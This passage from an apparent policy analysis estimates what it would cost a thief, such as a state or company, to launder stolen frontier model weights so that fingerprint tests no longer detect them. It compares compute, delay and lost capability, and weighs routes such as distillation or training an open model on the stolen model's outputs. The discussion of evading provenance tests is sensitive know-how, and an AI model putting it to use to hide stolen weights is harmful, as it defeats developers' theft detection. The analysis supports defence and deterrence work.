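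A rival's spending gives a rough idea of its total computing capacity. Denain and Wu estimate that Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute. At the rental prices used earlier, that would pay for 72 to 144 million chip-hours, or about 8,000 to 16,000 chips running for a year. At the chip speeds assumed there, they would perform between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. A company of Z.ai's size could therefore have repeated GPT-5's training run only by spending much, and perhaps all, of its research budget. Alibaba can afford far more, and budgets have grown since.

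The compute available for inference (running a finished model) is harder to estimate. Companies can switch chips between training and serving customers, and Chinese companies have rented many of their chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the US has tightened its rules on such rentals, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

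Chinese chips are a weaker substitute. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 × 10¹⁵ when running models, 25 times as many. The difference is smaller for generating text, because the speed often depends on how fast a chip can read the weights from its memory, and Nvidia's chip reads memory about five times as fast.

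A rival with these limits could use a stolen model in its own laboratories or intelligence services long before it could offer the model to millions of customers. Commercial buyers may also prefer cheaper models. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 for each task it solved reliably, compared with $12.50 for a comparable Claude model. Those are list prices, which include the seller's profit, but a large stolen model would also be expensive for the thief to run.

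Laundering the weights would compete for the same chips. If Epoch's estimates are right, 5% of the compute used to train Grok 4 is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max from scratch.

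## Laundering cost set against the gain: worked cases

Laundering takes compute and makes the stolen model less capable, while the theft gains the thief a lead measured in months. The two are easiest to compare in days. A well-resourced thief can usually find more money, but it can't recover time during which its rivals release better models.

### From compute to days

The delay caused by laundering is

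delay = s × C / R,

where s is the laundering share, C the compute used to train the stolen model, and R the compute the thief can apply per day. Lost capability also costs time. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by one point about every 25 days, so a laundered model that scores k points below the original is about 25 × k days older in effect. The fraction of the lead that the thief loses is therefore

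(s × C / R + 25 × k) / L,

where L is the lead in days. At a value of 1, the laundered model is no better than what the thief could have had without the theft.

The results below are arithmetic on rough published estimates, since nobody has documented the laundering of a frontier model. The examples use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for C, the estimate for xAI's Grok 4. It is the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, and no closed frontier model from 2026 has a published figure. L is 120 days, about the average lag of open models in early 2026. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which training uses 40%, so a chip performs

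10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

Repeating Grok 4's training would take 145 days on a cluster of 100,000 such chips and 723 days on a cluster of 20,000. The table shows the delay for three laundering shares, ignoring any lost capability.

| Laundering share | Delay with 100,000 chips | Lead lost | Delay with 20,000 chips | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days | 1% | 7 days | 6% |
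| 37.5% | 54 days | 45% | 271 days | 226% |
| 70% | 101 days | 84% | 506 days | 422% |

The break-even share, at which the thief loses the whole lead, is L × R / C, or about 83% for the larger cluster and 17% for the smaller one.

The 54 days depend heavily on the assumption that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining. At 15%, the 54 days become 145 and the lead is gone. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or 56% of the assumed peak, which would cut the 54 days to 38. Both of Epoch's figures rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the high speed may only reflect errors in the estimates.

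### What the three shares represent

In the 1% case, a thief has enough compute to repeat light methods many times. The fine-tuning that erased some planted marks used at most 0.005% of the original training tokens, and replacing a model's attention layers took less than 0.05% of its training compute. But neither method is known to remove intrinsic marks.

Further training equal to 37.5% of the original training was not enough to remove the fingerprints either. Llemma is separated from Llama-2-7B by that much training, and the tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* still found an overwhelming match. A thief who spent 54 days on the same kind of training could end up with a model that anyone with both sets of weights would recognise at once. If hiding the origin through ordinary training takes more than 83% of the original training, the thief loses the entire lead even on the larger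 cluster.

Laundering could also cost far less, since Llemma's developers weren't trying to hide anything. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that they can't list every change to the weights that leaves a model's answers intact. They retrained layers from scratch partly because they expected this to find any such change that could fool their test. They found none, but a thief who discovered one might need almost no compute.

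The 70% figure is the midpoint of the 60 to 80% that Lee and colleagues reported for repairing a heavily damaged copy of a model by distillation. Their models were tiny, and the copies kept part of the old weights. As a share of the original's training compute, the range is 40 to 107%, or 58 to 155 days on the larger cluster.

The experiments also give little reason to expect that a small amount of compute would remove most of the fingerprints. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning the removed skill rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent on repair. Resistance to relearning isn't the same as freedom from fingerprints, but the result suggests that traces of a model's earlier training fade gradually. Lee and colleagues expect developers to avoid the loss of ability they saw in Gemma-2-2B because developers have the compute, the pretraining data and their own methods,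 but a weight thief may have only the compute.

### Different leads and weaker copies

Published estimates of the lead range from about four to eight months, but the lead could be shorter if the thief steals an ageing model. The table shows how the break-even share changes with the lead and with lost capability.

| Lead | Index points lost | Break-even share, 100,000 chips | Break-even share, 20,000 chips |
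|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0 | 41% | 8% |
| 120 days | 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 120 days | 2 | 48% | 10% |
| 120 days | 4 | 14% | 3% |
| 240 days | 0 | 166% | 33% |
| 240 days | 4 | 97% | 19% |

Four points are half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the thief has a lead of 120 days, losing four points leaves only 20 days for laundering. Losing one point uses up as much time as a laundering share of 17% on the larger cluster, but only 3.5% on the smaller one. A thief with plenty of chips should therefore train longer if that prevents even a small loss.

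In distillation, choosing a smaller student saves compute but usually loses more capability. By the earlier formula, a full-size student that takes 70% of the teacher's training compute is trained on 52.5% as many tokens as the teacher was. With the same amount of text, a student half the teacher's size takes 44% of that compute, or 63 days on the larger cluster. A student a tenth of the size still takes 23%, because the thief has to run the full teacher on every token. That is 33 days on the larger cluster, or 165 days on the smaller one, which is longer than the whole lead.

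The loss of capability is probably worse than the delay. The scaling formulas of Busbridge and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter student that cost 6.7% of the stolen model's training compute but was only as good as a model trained from scratch with 9.2% of it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 9.2% of a given amount to the full amount takes

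ln(1 / 0.092) / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years.

Training methods also improve, so the student would be less than a year and a half behind. But compute and methods together would have to improve more than a thousandfold a year to shrink the gap to 120 days. A student that cost 33% as much as the original performed as well as a model trained with a quarter of the original compute, which puts it about ten months behind by the same calculation. The formulas come from fairly small models without post-training and could be wrong for a frontier model. Still, they suggest that a thief who distils into a fresh network using ordinary web text could lose the entire lead, even with unlimited chips.

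By contrast, training an existing open model on the stolen model's solutions takes very little compute, and the thief keeps whatever part of the gap between the two models the training closes. If the open model is 120 days behind and the training closes half the gap, the thief has a 60-day lead that weight comparisons can't expose. Nobody has measured how much of the gap this method would close for a frontier model. Of the routes considered here, it seems the most likely to keep some of the lead with little compute, though mainly for particular skills such as programming.

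### Models that took less compute

Grok 4 is an expensive example. The next table assumes the smaller cluster and a lead of 120 days, and uses Epoch AI's compute estimates for models of different sizes. Most of these models are too old to give anyone such a lead now, so their names only stand for amounts of compute.

| Stolen model | Training compute (FLOP) | Delay at 37.5% | Delay at 70% | Break-even share |
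|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 21 days | 395% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 days | 67 days | 126% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 81 days | 152 days | 55% |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 271 days | 506 days | 17% |

Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. When it checked its estimates of model compute based on benchmark scores against known cases, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

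GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on the Capabilities Index but took 13% as much compute to train. If laundering requires the same share of training compute for both, a thief with 20,000 chips could launder GPT-5 in 36 days and have a better model than Grok 4. The compute needed for laundering depends on how much compute the developer used, not on how capable the model is, so a thief gains more capability per day of laundering by stealing from an efficient developer.

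The required share may be different for newer models, however. Llama 2's training compute went almost entirely into pretraining, whereas newer models also get a lot of reinforcement learning, which may move the weights less. If most of a model's intrinsic mark comes from pretraining, a thief might have to match only some fraction of the pretraining compute, and the actual delays would be shorter than those in the table.

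Larger models help the developer because they take longer to launder. After another year of fivefold growth, a thief with 100,000 chips would face the delays now listed for a thief with 20,000, unless its cluster also grew.

### Whether a state would notice the price

The sums are small for a government. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, so a 37.5% share would be $184 million and a 70% share would be $343 million. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion.

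China's supply of chips also looks ample. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This unit converts other chips according to their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If all 2.8 million worked on one stolen model at the speed assumed above, they would reach a share of 37.5% in two days. A tenth of them would need 19 days. On these figures, laundering would use little of the computing power available to a state that has just stolen a frontier model.

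But those chips don't form one cluster, and many of them don't belong to the state. ChinaTalk's median estimates break down as follows.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented or operated abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the overseas chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. Those delays would hardly matter if the whole run took place inside one foreign data center. A thief has a better reason to avoid these chips, because it would have to put the stolen weights on machines that someone else controls, possibly an American company.

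Nvidia also wouldn't service a cluster built from the smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well anyone else could. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number at 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

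A single site is a more realistic measure of what a thief could use. The Horinger data center has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If its chips trained as efficiently as those assumed here, Horinger would reach a share of 37.5% in 67 days and 70% in 125. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would cut those times to 38 and 72 days.

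Clusters available to individual companies may be smaller. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether this is technically plausible. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B is equivalent to about a third of an H100, and the 910C to about three quarters. If Meituan's chips were similar, its cluster would equal 17,000 to 38,000 H100s, and its break-even share for Grok 4 would be 14 to 32%.

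A state can easily carry out the laundering, but it may have to occupy one of the country's best data centers for two months or more. A government could do this if it treated the theft as a top priority, but it has no need to remove the fingerprints if it only wants the model for its intelligence service.

American frontier companies could launder a model much faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that about half of its compute that year went to research and development. With that half, OpenAI would reach a share of 37.5% in about six days. But a company with that much compute can train its own frontier models and would gain little from a stolen one.

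### Whether the delay uses up a short lead

The argument that laundering defeats the purpose of the theft is strongest for a company with about 20,000 good chips. Laundering would use up a 120-day lead once the share reaches 17%, or 10% if the laundered model is two points worse. The company would also have to find out by trial and error which training hides the model's origin without damaging it. Test runs totaling half the length of the final run would lower those thresholds to 11% and 6%.

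Frontier models keep improving while the thief launders the stolen weights. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use 3.3 times as much compute by the end of a 271-day laundering run and 9 times as much after 506 days. Honest developers face a similar problem, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods and may still finish with the better model. Epoch AI has modelled this trade-off, using trends in algorithms, hardware prices and budgets, to estimate how long a training run can sensibly last. A thief has even less reason to begin a very long run, because the stolen weights are already becoming outdated when it starts.

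However, the conclusion depends on laundering shares that nobody has established. A determined thief might need 5% instead of 37.5%, in which case the smaller cluster could finish the laundering in 36 days. The thief could also steal a model that took less compute to train.

Some of the training may also improve the model. If 37.5% more training made a stolen model four points better at the tasks the thief cared about, the gain would be worth 100 days. The delay on the larger cluster is 54 days, so the thief would gain time overall. On the smaller cluster, the same improvement would reduce the net delay from 271 days to 171, which is still longer than the lead. Such an improvement is less likely for a frontier model than it was for Llama 2.

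Heavy laundering of a very large model therefore makes no sense for a company with few chips. The company has a usable way to sell what it stole only if light laundering works, and whether it does is unknown.

### Using the original during the delay

A thief can benefit from stolen weights before removing their fingerprints. From the first day, it can run the original model privately to write code, analyse intelligence or generate training data, while using other chips to prepare the version it plans to release.

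Dividing the chips slows the laundering but leaves plenty of capacity for running the model. If half of the 100,000 chips do the laundering, a share of 37.5% takes 109 days instead of 54. If, as before, the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the other 50,000 chips run it at 10% of their peak speed, they would generate about 2.2 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, they would take a little over eight days to generate 18 trillion tokens, the number Alibaba reported for training Qwen2.5.

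Private access to the stolen model may also speed up the thief's own research during the delay. If research went faster by a fraction *a*, the thief would recover *a* × *d* days of progress over a delay of *d* days. A 20% speedup would recover about 22 days of a 109-day delay. To make up for the entire delay, the model would have to double the speed of research. *AI 2027* assumes large effects of this kind, but nobody has shown that a stolen model would have them.

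This argument strongly supports the claim that a thief can still gain despite laundering, but gives much weaker support to the claim that laundering costs nothing. The thief gets the private benefits whether or not it releases a clean copy, so those benefits don't offset the cost of making one. Laundering is worthwhile only if selling or publishing the model brings enough benefit in the days that remain. If the thief divides its chips as in the example, only 11 of the 120 days are left when the clean copy is ready, compared with 66 if it uses every chip for laundering.

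A company could sell access to the original model until the laundered version is ready. But the developer could then check the unaltered model just by querying it, including with any secret questions it had planted. Any answers the developer saved would still be evidence after the switch.

The answer therefore depends on what the thief wants. Laundering hardly affects an intelligence agency or a laboratory that uses the model only to speed up its own research. For a company that needs customers, the delay leaves less time to earn money from the theft.

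### How much to spend against unknown tests

A thief can't check its altered copy against secret tests, so it doesn't know when to stop training. Once the published tests no longer detect the fingerprint, each additional day of training reduces a risk of detection that the thief can't measure.

In an invented example, a thief with 100,000 chips has stolen Grok 4, and the published tests stop working at a laundering share of 20%. At that point the thief believes there is a 50% chance that a secret test would still expose the model, and each further 20% halves that chance. If exposure would wipe out the remaining lead, the expected lead is the remaining lead multiplied by the chance of avoiding exposure.

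| Laundering share | Chance of escaping | Expected lead, if L is 120 days | Expected lead, if L is 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 46 days | 106 days |
| 40% | 75% | 47 days | 137 days |
| 60% | 87.5% | 29 days | 134 days |

With the shorter lead, doubling the training from 20% to 40% gains the thief almost nothing, and increasing it to 60% leaves the thief worse off. Doubling is clearly worthwhile with the longer lead. A thief with a short lead therefore has reason to accept a higher risk of exposure, which gives developers whose models become outdated quickly a better chance of catching the thief.

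But if exposure also brought sanctions or lawsuits as damaging to the thief as losing 100 days, stopping at 20% would leave it slightly worse off than not releasing the model. If it stopped at 40%, it would still expect a gain of 22 days. A developer can therefore make laundering more expensive by increasing the penalties for exposure, without inventing a better test.

The date of exposure also matters. If a thief has a four-month lead and a new test exposes the theft after a year, it is too late to take back the customers the thief has already won. Exposure can still support a claim for damages or harm the thief's reputation, and a company with assets abroad has more to fear from this than an anonymous group does.

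Secrecy has a drawback for developers, though. A thief decides how much to spend based on its estimate of the risk rather than the actual risk, so it may ignore a secret mark it has never heard of. To deter theft, a developer has to convince thieves that good private tests exist without revealing enough for them to defeat the tests.

### Laundering compared with independent training

Even heavy laundering costs less than developing the same model independently. On the larger cluster, repeating Grok 4's final run takes 145 days and laundering at 70% takes 101. The real difference is much greater, because an independent developer also has to pay for experiments. If the final run took the same part of research compute as at MiniMax (22.6%) or Z.ai (12.3%), the whole project would cost

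$490 million / 0.226 ≈ $2.2 billion, or $490 million / 0.123 ≈ $4.0 billion.

Laundering at 70% would cost 9 to 16% of that, and laundering at 37.5% would cost 5 to 8%. Frontier developers spend more in total. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion.

This comparison makes laundering look more worthwhile than it is, because nobody would now choose to repeat Grok 4's training. A competitor without the stolen weights would start from an open model, train a more efficient one or learn from American models through their public interfaces. The 120-day lead already reflects these alternatives. Laundering can therefore be not worth doing even when it costs far less than repeating the developer's work.

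### What else the compute could produce

The same chips could train new models. The table shows how many complete final training runs each laundering budget would cover, using Epoch AI's compute estimates.

| Share of Grok 4's compute | Runs like Kimi K2.5 | Runs like Qwen3-Max | Runs like GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 37.5% | 32 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 60 | 23 | 5.3 |

The smallest share considered so far, 1% of Grok 4's training compute, is nearly as much as Moonshot used for the final run of Kimi K2.5, which came out six months after Grok 4 and slightly outscored it. With experiments included at the ratios for MiniMax and Z.ai, a whole project like Kimi K2.5 would take between 2.6 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 to 9% of Grok 4's training compute. A company with Moonshot's skills that expected laundering to take more than this would have to consider building its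 next model instead. The new model's weights would contain no fingerprints from a stolen model, and the company would have the training records to prove it.

The choice is harder for a thief without such skills. It could buy the chips for a run like Kimi K2.5 and still produce a poor model, so even an expensive laundered copy might be better than anything it could train. But its lack of skill would also make laundering riskier, since it would have to hide the model's origin without damaging the model, and no published recipe exists for doing that at frontier scale.

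A skilled thief can also combine the two. A cluster of 20,000 chips performs 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 120 days, enough for two or three projects like Kimi K2.5. The thief could instead do one such project and spend most of the remaining compute running the stolen model to write training data, solve problems and check results. The new model would start from random weights and follow the thief's own design, so traces of the stolen model could reach it only through the training data. The compute would go towards a model the thief wanted anyway.
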